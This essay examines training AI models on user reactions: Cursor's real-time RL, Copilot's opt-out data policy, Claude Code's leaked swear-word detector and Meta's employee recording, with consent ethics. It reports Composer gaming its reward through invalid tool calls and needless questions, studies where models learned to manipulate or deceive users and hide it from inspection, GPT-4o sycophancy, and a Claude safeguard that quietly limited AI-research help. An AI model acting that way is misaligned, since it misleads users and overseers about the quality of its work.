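A company that wants its models to keep learning from users' reactions has to keep recording them, and the makers of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, do so all day long. They don't need a camera, because they learn from what programmers do with the code that Cursor's models write. In 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how these reactions change a model within hours. (RL stands for reinforcement learning.)

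### A new version every five hours

Composer is Cursor's model for larger jobs. A programmer asks it to fix a bug or add a feature, and it reads files, runs commands and changes the code. AI developers mostly train such models in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues think a simulation can copy the programmer's computer fairly well but not the programmer, so they also train Composer on its interactions with real users.

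Each cycle starts with a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, which Cursor serves to its users. Software in the editor records how they respond. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the fragments of words and code that a model reads and writes) from these exchanges and turns them into reward signals. It uses these signals to calculate how to adjust all the model's weights, which produces a new checkpoint. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through tests, including its own CursorBench, to catch anything that has become much worse. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint and starts again. The cycle takes about five hours.

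The speed has a technical purpose because each update strengthens or weakens things the model currently does, and so works best on reactions to the current version. Reactions to an older version make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. As a result, the programmer may use one version of Composer in the morning and another after lunch.

Jackson and colleagues report a live comparison for Composer 1.5. The rate at which its edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and the wait for a response fell by 10.3 per cent. They give neither the starting rates nor the number of users. The first two measures resemble the user reactions that Composer trains on, so they are better evidence that training changed how users responded than that it improved the code.

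### How a pause becomes a label

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a smaller model that suggests the next change as someone types. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance that the user accepts is $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

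$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25 per cent, so the model learns to show nothing when acceptance is less likely than that. The real reward is more complicated and depends on the suggestion's size, among other things.

The retrained Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If both figures are relative to the old model, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and ignored far fewer. Cursor achieved this real benefit without asking users to rate suggestions.

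A user accepts a suggestion by pressing a key but often rejects one by doing nothing, so developers need a rule for how long to wait before counting a suggestion as rejected. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain do not give Cursor's rule. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) gives one for an open-source imitation of Cursor's method, built on a coding assistant called Continue. The software reports each suggestion as either accepted or rejected, with no value for "unknown". It reports an acceptance if the user presses Tab, and a rejection if she does not press it within ten seconds or edits something else.

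RLinf's team had too few real users to test the rule on people, so they used a language model to simulate them. Training raised a small model's score from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, but another language model assigned the scores. The experiment therefore shows that the training software works, but not whether ten seconds of silence from a programmer is a meaningful signal.

### One session, from reactions to rewards

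Suppose a programmer at an online shop is writing the code that calculates a customer's bill. Her coding assistant uses RLinf's ten-second rule and the example rewards from Tab.

| What happens | Label | Reward | What she thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| It suggests a line that rounds the total, and she presses Tab | Accepted | 0.75 | She liked it |
| It suggests a check for empty baskets just as her manager calls her away | Rejected | −0.25 | She never read it |
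| It suggests a line she has already started to type, and she finishes it herself | Rejected | −0.25 | She agreed with it |
| It suggests a long calculation, which she accepts, reads properly and deletes | Accepted | 0.75 | She disliked it |

Three of the four labels are wrong. The rewards still add up to 1.0, close to the 1.25 they would total if they matched her actual opinions (0.75 for each suggestion she agreed with, −0.25 for the one she disliked, and 0 for the one she never saw). A developer who checked only the total would think the labels were fairly good. But training applies each reward to its own suggestion, so this session makes the model slightly less likely to check for empty baskets and slightly more likely to write the bad calculation.

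A developer can catch the last mistake by checking later whether the code is still there, as Cursor's persistence measure does. But this check can also be wrong. Suppose the manager had called the user away to explain that the shop was dropping its discount codes. She comes back and deletes forty lines of discount-handling code that Composer wrote that morning. The lines worked, but this measure would count them as a failure.

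Phone calls and changes of plan probably interrupt good and bad suggestions about equally often, so their effects should average out over millions of sessions. The ten-second limit is biased against long suggestions, which take longer to read and so are more likely to count as rejected whatever their quality. It is also biased against suggestions shown to people who read slowly or use a screen reader.

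### Whose edits Cursor may use

According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, Cursor does not train on data from users who have a setting called Privacy Mode turned on. If the setting is off, Cursor may store and train on their code, prompts and "editor actions", which presumably include accepting and deleting suggestions. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms, found the same wording in September 2026.

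Cursor's *Terms of Service* distinguish "Content", meaning what users put in and what the models suggest, from "Usage Data", which covers logs and "learnings" about how people use the product. Cursor promises not to train on Content unless the user has explicitly agreed, but it may process Usage Data to enhance its service without such agreement. The terms do not settle which category a discarded edit falls into. The code in it is Content, but the fact that someone discarded it looks more like Usage Data.

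The gap probably matters little for Composer's training, because the update changes the probability of a particular suggestion and so requires both the suggestion and the reaction. But a company can do a good deal with reactions and very little code. Jackson and colleagues describe an older filter in GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, that used 11 facts to decide whether to show a suggestion, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the last one.

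According to Cursor's *Security* page, more than half of all users have Privacy Mode on. Cursor's *Privacy and data* adds that it is on by default for team members, and gives other users instructions for switching it on. Composer therefore probably learns mostly from people who work alone, though companies use it too. If companies and people who work alone want different things from a coding assistant, Composer will tend to suit those who work alone.

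Some of the people Cursor learns from may never have chosen to share their data. In two threads on Cursor's forum, *Where to turn off data sharing?* and *Privacy mode settings don't show until you log in*, users complained that the installer had turned sharing on and would not let them refuse during installation. Nobody has confirmed these reports. If they are right, "explicitly agreed" in Cursor's terms is a weaker standard than Beauchamp and Faden's authorisation.

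Even a user who agreed may find that her agreement now covers something else. Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX, which also has the Grok models, had completed its purchase of the company in August 2026. Someone who decided in 2025 to help a small company improve its editor had no reason to expect that. Cursor's terms let it change the rules by posting new ones, and it treats continued use as acceptance. Such tacit consent is weak evidence of agreement from anyone who has not noticed the change.

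Leaving also has limited effect. Cursor promises to remove a departing user's data within 30 days and keep it out of future models, but it does not immediately retrain existing ones. When training produces each checkpoint by adjusting the last, her reactions could still influence later versions long after Cursor has deleted the record of them.

### Two ways Composer avoided bad scores

Models sometimes learn to earn a high reward without doing what the developer wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Jackson and colleagues report two cases from Composer's training on real users.

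The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor at first threw away any example that contained an invalid tool call, so an invalid call could never earn a negative reward. Training therefore made Composer more likely to issue one on tasks it would probably fail. If, for example, success earned 1 and failure −1, an attempt with a 30 per cent chance of success would earn −0.4 on average, while an invalid call would earn 0. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

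The second case was subtler, because asking a clarifying question is often the right response to an ambiguous request. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalised for code it had not written, so training made it more likely to ask a question instead of making a risky edit. The reward never made asking another question worse than making an edit. Jackson and colleagues noticed in their monitoring that the share of responses containing edits was falling steeply, and they changed the reward.

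While this went on, people who had asked for working code got broken commands and needless questions. Mistakes in the reward wasted the time of customers who did not know they were part of a training run, while in a simulation the same mistakes would have wasted only computing time.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users also protect against reward hacking, because people trying to get work done are harder to satisfy than a benchmark. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, increasing it leads to a better model "by definition", and they treat each attempted hack as a bug report.

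That is reasonable for failures that users can see. But a programmer will keep code with a hidden security flaw if it runs, and will not complain about it. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, while such a flaw can take months to surface. Both of Cursor's hacks also exploited the scoring without making users easier to satisfy. If a model learned instead to make bad work look good, users would keep more edits and complain less, and Cursor's measures would show an improvement.

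### Training a model to produce the reaction

Rewarding a model based on users' reactions makes it more likely to do whatever produces those reactions. A model can get a programmer to keep an edit by writing better code, but it could also describe the edit more confidently, leave out a warning that would have made her hesitate, or make changes too dull to seem worth checking. Training reinforces all of these equally if they work equally well. A user whose reactions train a model is therefore both a source of data and a target of influence, because training favors outputs that make people like her react in the desired way.

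OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) in check. Before the release, some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the users who tried it appeared to like it, and OpenAI went ahead.

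Explicit feedback was the signal that rewarded flattery, as in *CharacterFlywheel*. Cursor's engineers also worry that ratings come mainly from the sort of people who click on them, according to ZenML's summary of a discussion among them. They consider other signals, including whether code "sticks around", whether users switch to another model, and whether users leave Cursor. These signals are harder to improve with flattery alone. But a person who rates an answer can decide not to reward a compliment, and she loses that choice when she doesn't know she is sending a signal.

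Experiments suggest that training on users' reactions can teach models not only to flatter but, worse, to manipulate and deceive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users who wanted advice, emotional support or help with a booking. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive these users. When only 2 per cent of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else, so a developer who inspected a sample of conversations might see nothing wrong. Using another model to filter out bad answers during training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

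In later work, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users (*Moloch's Bargain*). In one setting, sales rose by 6.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14 per cent. Simulated people may be easier to fool than real ones, so neither experiment shows how often this would happen in a product. But there is direct evidence that real people reward flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people talk to AI models about personal conflicts (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*). Participants rated sycophantic answers as better and trusted the models that gave them more, even though the answers made them less willing to repair the relationship.

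A defender of Cursor could reply that every business adjusts its products to customers' reactions. Nobody accuses bakers of optimising against the public when they make more of the bread that sells. Programmers are also unusually hard to fool, since they can run the code and see whether it works. This is a good reply, and nothing Cursor has published suggests that Composer manipulates anyone. Its reported failures annoyed users but did not deceive them. But the reply is weaker where people cannot easily check what they get, such as advice about a marriage or a thousand lines of code that nobody has time to read.

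Coding may be moving in that direction. Jackson and colleagues expect Composer to work alone for hours before returning a finished result. They think feedback will be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a complete outcome. The user will also have watched less of the work, so her judgement may depend more on how the model presents it. Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which could fit each one's habits better but would also learn what persuades a much smaller group of people.

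A programmer who turns on Privacy Mode stops supplying data to train Composer, but she still uses a model that Cursor trained, with other people's data, to get users to keep its edits. She can avoid this only by using a different model.

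## What GitHub Copilot and Claude Code told their users

The companies behind GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, two popular alternatives to the coding assistant Cursor, also collect information about how users react. In March 2026 GitHub, a code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, announced that it would soon train on this information and gave people a month to object. Six days after the announcement, Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code, and readers found a list of words that the program used to detect frustrated users. Anthropic had not told users about the list, but it seems to have used it for something much milder than training.

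### GitHub's new default

On 25 March, GitHub said that from 24 April it would train its models on interaction data from Copilot's individual plans (Free, Pro and Pro+) unless users opted out. According to the IT company Classmethod, GitHub had stated as recently as 3 March that it did not use data from any plan for training.

The data includes what users type to Copilot, the comments and documentation they write, and the names of their files. It also includes which outputs they accept or modify, the code around their cursor, and "navigation patterns", which presumably means how they move around a project. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are the only item on the list that users always mean as feedback. GitHub does not mention pauses or rejected suggestions in the announcement, but "interactions with Copilot features" is broad enough to cover both. GitHub also does not explain how it will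 use the data in training. One way would be to reward the model for edits that users keep, as Cursor does.

GitHub exempted Copilot Business and Enterprise customers and any enterprise-owned repository (a project's stored code). Students and teachers who get the Pro plan free are also exempt, according to heise's *Only with opt-out*. Users who had already refused to let GitHub collect this data for product improvement did not have to refuse again.

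GitHub says it does not train on private repositories "at rest", meaning the stored files. But when someone works in a private repository with Copilot on, Copilot processes some of the code, and GitHub may train on that code unless they have opted out. A user who skimmed the announcement could easily miss the distinction.

GitHub's main reason for training on user data is that its models learn things from real use that they don't learn from public code. It had already trained on data from Microsoft employees, and it reports that users then accepted more suggestions in several programming languages. As with Cursor's figures, this doesn't show that the code improved. GitHub also expects the models to write more secure code and catch more bugs, but it gives no figures for either.

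Many developers objected. HotHardware's *GitHub Reverses Course And Will Train AI On Your Copilot Data* reported 172 downvotes and 66 mostly negative comments on GitHub's discussion thread. The people who responded are a tiny and probably unrepresentative fraction of Copilot's users, but some of their complaints were good. According to heise, users complained that the setting covers a whole account, so they cannot share data from one repository and withhold it from another. Others wanted a discount for helping to improve a product that GitHub sells.

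The lack of a separate training setting for each repository matters most to people who work on other people's code. A freelancer may have one client who doesn't mind training and another who would object. Washington State University dealt with this in its *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy*, which bars people from using personal Copilot plans with the university's code unless they have turned training off and obtained written approval.

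### The same default at other companies

GitHub also defended its policy as standard industry practice, and the evidence supports this. Stanford researchers led by Jennifer King read 28 privacy policies and related documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that all six companies trained on users' chats by default and that some offered no way to opt out. The researchers recommended that developers train only on data from people who have opted in.

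A practice can be common and still be unwelcome to users. Under contextual integrity, the companies that receive information cannot turn a practice into a norm just by all adopting it. Copilot's users also had little time to get used to a new norm if GitHub was still saying in early March that it did not train on their data.

Companies that want training data can at least require people to say whether they allow it. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing Claude users until 8 October 2025 to choose whether to allow training, after which they had to choose before they could continue. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) describes this as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new terms allow training unless the user disables the setting. Someone in a hurry could presumably accept without thinking.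 But Claude users who ignored the notice would eventually have been asked again, unlike Copilot users, who started supplying data on 24 April if they ignored GitHub's notice.

### The word list in Claude Code

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code. One file contained a regular expression, a pattern that a program searches for in text. PCWorld's *Claude Code is scanning your messages for curse words* (2026) reports that Claude Code used it to check every message a user sent for "wtf", "horrible", "this sucks" and several ruder phrases.

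Aras reports in *Notes from Reading Claude Code's Leaked Source* that after a match, Claude Code set a value called "is_negative" to true in its analytics log, without storing the prompt's text there. A second value recorded messages such as "continue" and "keep going", which might show that Claude had stopped too early.

Anthropic did not respond to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*. The usual explanation, that the list was a "product health metric" and did not change the model's responses, comes from Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the code. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, confirmed part of it on social media. Tangermann's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language* quotes him as calling the flag "one of the signals" of whether people are having a good experience. He added that the team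 put it on a dashboard under a rude name.

A user who swears at Claude does so deliberately, but she probably does not mean to add to a chart at Anthropic. Some users may have intended this. In the discussion under Slashdot's *Claude Code Leak Reveals a 'Stealth' Mode for GenAI Code Contributions* (2026), one commenter said he had used angry words hoping they would reach Anthropic as feedback. He was surprised only that the detector was so crude. It missed other languages and polite frustration, and another commenter noted that it would count "wtf! It is working!" as negative.

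### Counting frustration and training on it

A crude detector can still be good enough to track changes in user frustration. Suppose 5 per cent of prompts come from frustrated users and the list catches 40 per cent of them, so the chart shows 2 per cent. If a bad release raises the true share to 6 per cent, the chart rises to 2.4 per cent. Both figures are far too low, but the engineers can see from the increase that something went wrong.

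To train on the flags, Anthropic would have to link each one to the answer before it and lower that answer's reward. Mistaken flags would then matter more, since programmers also swear at their own bugs. The model might also learn to calm people down instead of fixing their code. One Slashdot commenter suspected that companies would use frustration signals to soothe customers and keep them.

None of the developers quoted in these accounts found Anthropic using the flag for training, but they could hardly have found it in the leaked code. The leak contained the program that runs on the user's computer, and any training would happen later, on Anthropic's own machines. Kim could see that the program did not use the flag to change Claude's behaviour. Cherny's comment, as quoted, does not address training.

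Anthropic may train on angry prompts even without the flag. According to *Data usage*, the company trains on Claude Code sessions, including whatever the user typed, from consumer accounts whose training setting is on. It does not train on business customers' prompts unless they choose to provide them. But telemetry is on by default for those who connect directly to Anthropic, so Anthropic presumably used the list to count their swearing too.

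The same page describes telemetry as "operational metrics such as latency, reliability, and usage patterns". Anthropic used those words in an earlier version too, and neither description mentions frustration. Few readers would guess that "usage patterns" included how often they swore. Users could turn off all telemetry through a technical setting, but those who did not know about the list had no particular reason to do so.

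Anthropic's description also did not cover how long it kept the flags or whether it used them to choose conversations for training. According to Aras, the analytics data included a session identifier, so an engineer could perhaps match a flag to a stored conversation. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Scientific American that how a company uses such a signal is "a separate governance question" from how simple the detector is. She worries that signals collected for one purpose end up being used for another.

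Anthropic was clearer about its pop-up survey, which asks users how Claude is doing. The company promises not to train on the answers. Its documentation contains no such promise about the word list, so Anthropic promises users more protection for a rating they chose to give than for a signal they did not know they were sending.

### Whether silence after a notice is consent

GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* explains that users grant the company a licence to train on their inputs and outputs unless they opt out. This treats silence as permission, which can be legitimate. In *Tacit Consent and Political Obligation* (1976), the philosopher A. John Simmons describes board members who consent by staying silent when their chairman tells them the next meeting will be on a different day and asks whether anyone objects.

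Simmons sets conditions for treating silence as consent. In his example of a board meeting, silence would not count if the members were asleep, or if the chairman required anyone who objected to cut off an arm. The table applies a slightly simplified version of his conditions to the two coding assistants.

| Condition for tacit consent | Copilot's training | Claude Code's word list |
|---|---|---|
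| People know that the situation calls for their consent | Only if they saw a notice | No |
| They have a reasonable time to object and know how | Yes, 30 days, if they saw a notice | No |
| They know when that time ends | Yes, and they can still opt out later | No |
| Objecting is reasonably easy | Yes, through one setting | Only by turning off telemetry |
| Objecting does not cost them dearly | Yes, they keep every feature | Probably |

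GitHub does well on every condition for tacit consent except awareness. The chairman can see that the people at the table are listening. Under its terms, however, GitHub treats a user who read the notice and did nothing the same as one who never saw it, even though only the first has tacitly consented.

GitHub's announcement obscures this difference. It describes the data it may collect "should you decide to participate" and thanks people who "choose to help", although someone can take part in the programme without ever having heard of it. GitHub could defend its default by pointing to its benefits, as one could defend "presumed consent" to organ donation, instead of describing inaction as a choice. It partly does so in Europe, where it bases this use of personal data on its "legitimate interest", a legal ground that does not depend on consent.

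### What a silent user has agreed to

A user who read the notice and deliberately left the setting on has consented to something, but it isn't obvious how much. In *The Scope of Consent* (2021), the philosopher Tom Dougherty argues that the actions a person's consent covers depend on the evidence for how others should interpret it, rather than on what she privately intended to permit or what she succeeded in communicating. For example, if a woman lends a neighbour her car "for the shopping", he has good evidence that he may drive it to the supermarket but none that he may take it on holiday.

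Silence provides very little evidence of this kind, so anyone interpreting the user's silence has to look at the notice she was responding to. On Dougherty's view, her consent plausibly covers training on suggestions she accepted, which GitHub listed plainly. It is much less clear that her consent covers measuring how long she hesitated before rejecting a suggestion. If her private intentions determined the scope of her consent, it might be narrower still, because she probably never thought about hesitation.

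GitHub's terms also allow the list of products to grow, and Brethof AI's *GitHub Copilot in VS Code review* reports that the policy now also applies to a plan called Max. GitHub's affiliates, including Microsoft, may use the data to develop AI, though a user's opt-out applies to them too. Someone who agreed to help improve Copilot's code suggestions has not obviously agreed to help Microsoft with other models. Even a user who read the notice carefully could not consent for the colleague who wrote the code around her cursor.

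Claude Code's users, by contrast, had no notice about the word list to interpret. When a programmer types "this sucks", she lets Claude read it so that Claude can respond. Anthropic might argue that she also expects the company to monitor how well its product works. That seems plausible for counting crashes, and perhaps even swear words, but it would be hard to claim that she agreed to training on the flag.

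### How much the default decides

There is strong evidence that silence does not reliably show agreement. In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), Johnson, Bellman and Lohse asked people who had taken an online health survey whether they wanted to hear about more surveys. About 48 per cent agreed when they had to tick a box to say yes (opt-in), and about 96 per cent were counted as agreeing when they had to tick a box to say no (opt-out). If silence reliably showed agreement, the two rates would be about the same.

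A simple model helps to show what these figures mean. Suppose a share $n$ of people leave the box alone whatever it says, and a share $p$ of the others want to agree. Then

$$\text{opt-in} = (1-n)\,p \qquad\qquad \text{opt-out} = n + (1-n)\,p$$

The difference between the two results is $n$, or 48 per cent. Half of the people who seemed to agree under opt-out would therefore seem to refuse under opt-in, despite doing nothing in either case. But $p$ is 0.48 / 0.52, or about 92 per cent, so nearly everyone who was attentive was willing.

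An opt-out default can therefore match what most people want even if it is weak evidence of what any one person wants. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein found something similar when they asked people to imagine deciding whether to become organ donors. About 42 per cent agreed under opt-in and 82 per cent under opt-out. When people had to choose without a default, 79 per cent agreed, much closer to the opt-out result.

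The comparison with organ donation gives GitHub's policy some support, but organ donation saves lives, and people may not feel the same way about improving Copilot. GitHub could find out by requiring a random sample of its users to choose whether to allow training on their data. If 80 per cent agreed, the default would look like a reasonable guess about everyone else, but if only 30 per cent did, GitHub would know that it was mostly training on data from people who would have refused.

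### Too many settings to manage

In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), the legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that privacy law relies too heavily on giving people notices and choices. People often don't read the notices, or misunderstand them. Solove thinks even well-informed, rational people would fail to manage their own privacy, because too many organisations collect their data and because they can't predict what a company will later learn by combining harmless pieces of it.

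A programmer who uses Copilot, Claude Code and Cursor has to find three sets of controls with different names, and check them again when the terms change. Even professional researchers at Stanford needed 28 documents to work out what six companies did. The programmer might reasonably decide that a record of how she moves between files is harmless, without knowing what someone could infer from a year of such records.

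Solove calls the problem a dilemma because the obvious alternative is for the law to make people's choices for them, even though some are happy to share their data. In *Murky Consent* (2024), he suggests that the law should treat most privacy consent as doubtful permission, which would allow a company to do less and leave it with duties to the people who consented. That seems about right for Copilot, where a silent user's permission might support training on the suggestions she accepted, as long as GitHub does not use the data in ways that would surprise her.

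### The defence of opt-out, tested on GitHub's terms

The best argument for opt-out is that it saves effort for people who don't mind, gives developers broad data, and leaves everyone else a real chance to refuse. GitHub's terms strongly support the last point, because users who decline lose no features and GitHub kept the choices of those who had already refused. Both facts suggest that GitHub was not trying to trap people.

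Opting out only stops GitHub from collecting a user's data from that point on. She can ask GitHub to delete her personal data, but GitHub did not promise in its announcement to remove the effects of earlier training. A user who discovers the setting in August has therefore contributed four months of data that she may never be able to take back. GitHub could have reduced this problem by holding the first few months of data and reminding users before training on it.

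GitHub leaves out the data of all its business customers because, it says, data protection agreements cover them. This weakens the argument for collecting data from everyone else by default, which is that opt-in data would come mostly from enthusiasts and a model trained on it might serve other users less well. Programmers at businesses may also work quite differently from people with individual plans. If GitHub can build a good product without their data, it is harder to argue that it needs data from every individual who has not noticed a setting.

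The opt-out saves people who don't care the few seconds it would take to answer a question, but people who do care have to learn about the policy, find the setting, and remember to check it for every account. This is still a small burden for most programmers, who are better than most people at finding settings.

Copilot Free users could be seen as giving their data in fair exchange for a free service. But the policy also covers Pro and Pro+, whose users generally pay, so the developers who asked for a discount had a reasonable argument.

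### Whether the practices could survive publicity

A different test applies to Anthropic's silence about its word list. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the person who takes it could not openly state the principle behind it. A plan that works only if its victims don't know about it fails this test.

The word list probably passes, at least as Kim and Cherny describe it. Anthropic could have written, "We count prompts that contain swear words, to see whether a new release is annoying people." A few users would have objected and others would have sworn more, but the chart would still have been useful. Cherny said much the same in public after the leak and apparently saw no need to apologise.

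Anthropic had a more open version for its own staff. According to a developer whom Tangermann quotes, Claude Code displayed a request to share the transcript when an Anthropic employee seemed frustrated. The employee could see that the program had made an inference, and could correct it or refuse. The feature shows that Anthropic could reveal the inference without making it useless, although a pop-up after every swear word would irritate customers.

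Other uses of the same flag would be harder to disclose. One Slashdot commenter claims that some industries track frustration to find out whether they are spending too much on service, since a company with no unhappy customers could be wasting money. A company could not say in its documentation that it counts users' swearing to see how much worse it can make the service before they leave. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but because it had not described the list at all, users who heard about it had to guess how Anthropic used it.

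Users had more reason for suspicion later in the year. In June, Willison (2026) reported that Anthropic had apologised for a safeguard that made Claude less helpful with some AI research without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic promised to make the safeguard visible, a clear case of a company abandoning secrecy once enough people knew about it. In July, Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) described another hidden mechanism in Claude Code.

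GitHub passes the test because it published its plan before carrying it out. But Kant warned that openness does not prove an action is right, because someone with enough power does not need to hide what he is doing. GitHub could announce an unpopular default and go ahead despite the downvotes, since few developers were likely to leave over a setting they could turn off.

A harder version of the test would require GitHub to state its reason for choosing opt-out. It could not openly say that many users would refuse if asked, but it could say that most wouldn't mind and that it didn't want to bother them. A survey of its users could show whether that is true.

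## Meta's recording of employees' keystrokes and mouse movements

In April 2026 Meta began recording how its American employees used their work computers. At first they could not turn the recording off, whereas Copilot users could opt out of GitHub's training and keep using the product. Objecting was also riskier for Meta's employees, because the company that wanted their data was their employer.

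### From the announcement to the suspension

Meta called the programme the Model Capability Initiative. According to Fortune's *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI* (2026), the software captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots in designated work apps and websites. Meta wanted to build agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. An internal announcement quoted in Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) said that models were good at coding but still lacked basic skills, such as choosing from drop-down menus and using keyboard shortcuts.

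When an employee asked about opting out, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that the recording software could observe Gmail, and that Bosworth advised anyone with concerns not to check personal email at work. Meta promised not to use the data in performance reviews and said it had safeguards for sensitive content. It excluded its European staff, which Platformer attributes to privacy law and worker protections in Europe. In the same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce.

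Employees worried that the software would record passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Some also feared that they were training their replacements, and Bosworth's memo described a future in which agents "primarily do the work". By early June more than 1,500 people had signed a petition against the programme. Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, as Toohey (2026) reports in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*. The petition eventually passed 1,800 signatures, and its supporters demanded that Meta scrap the programme "entirely, immediately, forever".

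Employees could pause the recording before opening a bank statement, but they couldn't anticipate a colleague's sudden message about his divorce. Employees who asked for an exemption had to let Meta know they objected.

On 22 June Meta announced that it was suspending the programme, after one of its engineers discovered that people across the company could access the collected data. The exposed material reportedly included private conversations, performance data and transcriptions (Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*). Meta said it had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly. *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the software had captured exchanges between American and European employees, even though Meta had excluded its European staff from the programme.

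Meta described the programme as suspended, not cancelled, and indicated that participation would be optional if it returned. By mid-September 2026 the company had not explained how it had used the data or said whether it had trained any model on it. No news of a restart, a cancellation or a deletion of the data seems to have followed.

### What a recording of work teaches a model

Chang and colleagues used mouse movements as evidence of which answer a person preferred, whereas Meta wanted examples for its models to imitate. It has not described its method. The standard way to learn from demonstrations is to split each recording into pairs, with $s_t$ for what was on the screen and $a_t$ for what the person did next. Training then adjusts the weights $w$ to make the recorded actions more probable, by maximising

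$$\sum_t \log \pi_w(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Suppose an employee wants to move a meeting to another day. She opens the wrong menu, stops for three seconds, closes it and finds the date in a different one. Training an agent simply to imitate her makes it more likely to repeat all her actions, including the mistake. Developers could cut the mistake out, but they might keep it, because an agent that has learned only from flawless examples may not know how to recover from its own errors. Her mistake and recovery could therefore be more useful than the parts that went smoothly, although she would probably have left them out of a deliberate demonstration.

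### Why regulators doubt that employees can consent

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the European Union's national privacy regulators, said in its 2020 guidelines on consent that employees are unlikely to be able to refuse an employer's request without fearing harm or actually risking it. It therefore considers consent a doubtful basis for most uses of employees' data.

This does not require anyone to threaten her. If Meta had asked its staff for permission in April, they would have answered in the week of the lay-off announcement, without knowing who would choose the 8,000 employees to be laid off or on what grounds. Even if managers had meant to ignore the answers when choosing, employees would have had no way to check.

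In July, 26 employees sued Meta over the lay-offs. CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs* (2026) reports their claims that Meta used keystroke and activity-monitoring data to help choose whom to lay off, and that this disproportionately affected people on medical or family leave, who could not build up the scores. These claims are unproven, and the keystroke data may not have come from the Model Capability Initiative. Meta had said that it used the initiative's data only for training, but an employee deciding in April whether to agree would have had only that promise to rely on.

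Unequal power alone cannot invalidate consent, or hardly anyone could validly accept a job. The philosopher Robert Nozick, in "Coercion" (1969), suggested separating threats from offers by asking whether a proposal makes a person's situation worse or better than it would be in the normal and expected course of events. If Meta offered a bonus to volunteers, people who refused would be no worse off. Meta instead made the recording a condition of jobs people already had, which left anyone who refused worse off. An applicant who learns of the recording before she signs a contract is in a better position than existing staff would be if Meta changed their terms later, because she has not yet arranged her life around the job.

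The Board's guidelines allow for consent at work when refusing has no adverse consequences. In their example, an employer asks everyone who sits in part of an office for consent to be filmed there, and those who refuse get equivalent desks elsewhere until the film crew has gone. An optional version of Meta's programme could meet that standard if people who declined kept the same work and prospects, preferably without their managers being able to see who had declined.

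### Company machines and company time

An employer could reply that it doesn't need consent because it owns the laptop, pays for the hours and owns the code or documents produced in them. Companies have long asked experienced staff to write manuals and train new colleagues as part of their job. In Manson and O'Neill's terms, consent waives a claim, so it isn't needed if an employee has no claim against her employer learning how she files an expense report.

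It is a good argument for a narrow programme. If an employer asks a bookkeeper to record herself reconciling an account, she may dislike the task, but it is hard to see which of her rights the request violates. She might reasonably object that the recording will help to replace her. Platformer compares Meta's programme to Taylorism, the practice a century ago of timing factory workers and breaking skilled work into motions that employers could assign to cheaper workers. The bookkeeper's objection is mainly about bargaining, since her employer presumably set her salary without considering the value of her skill as training data, and it would remain even if the recording revealed nothing private.

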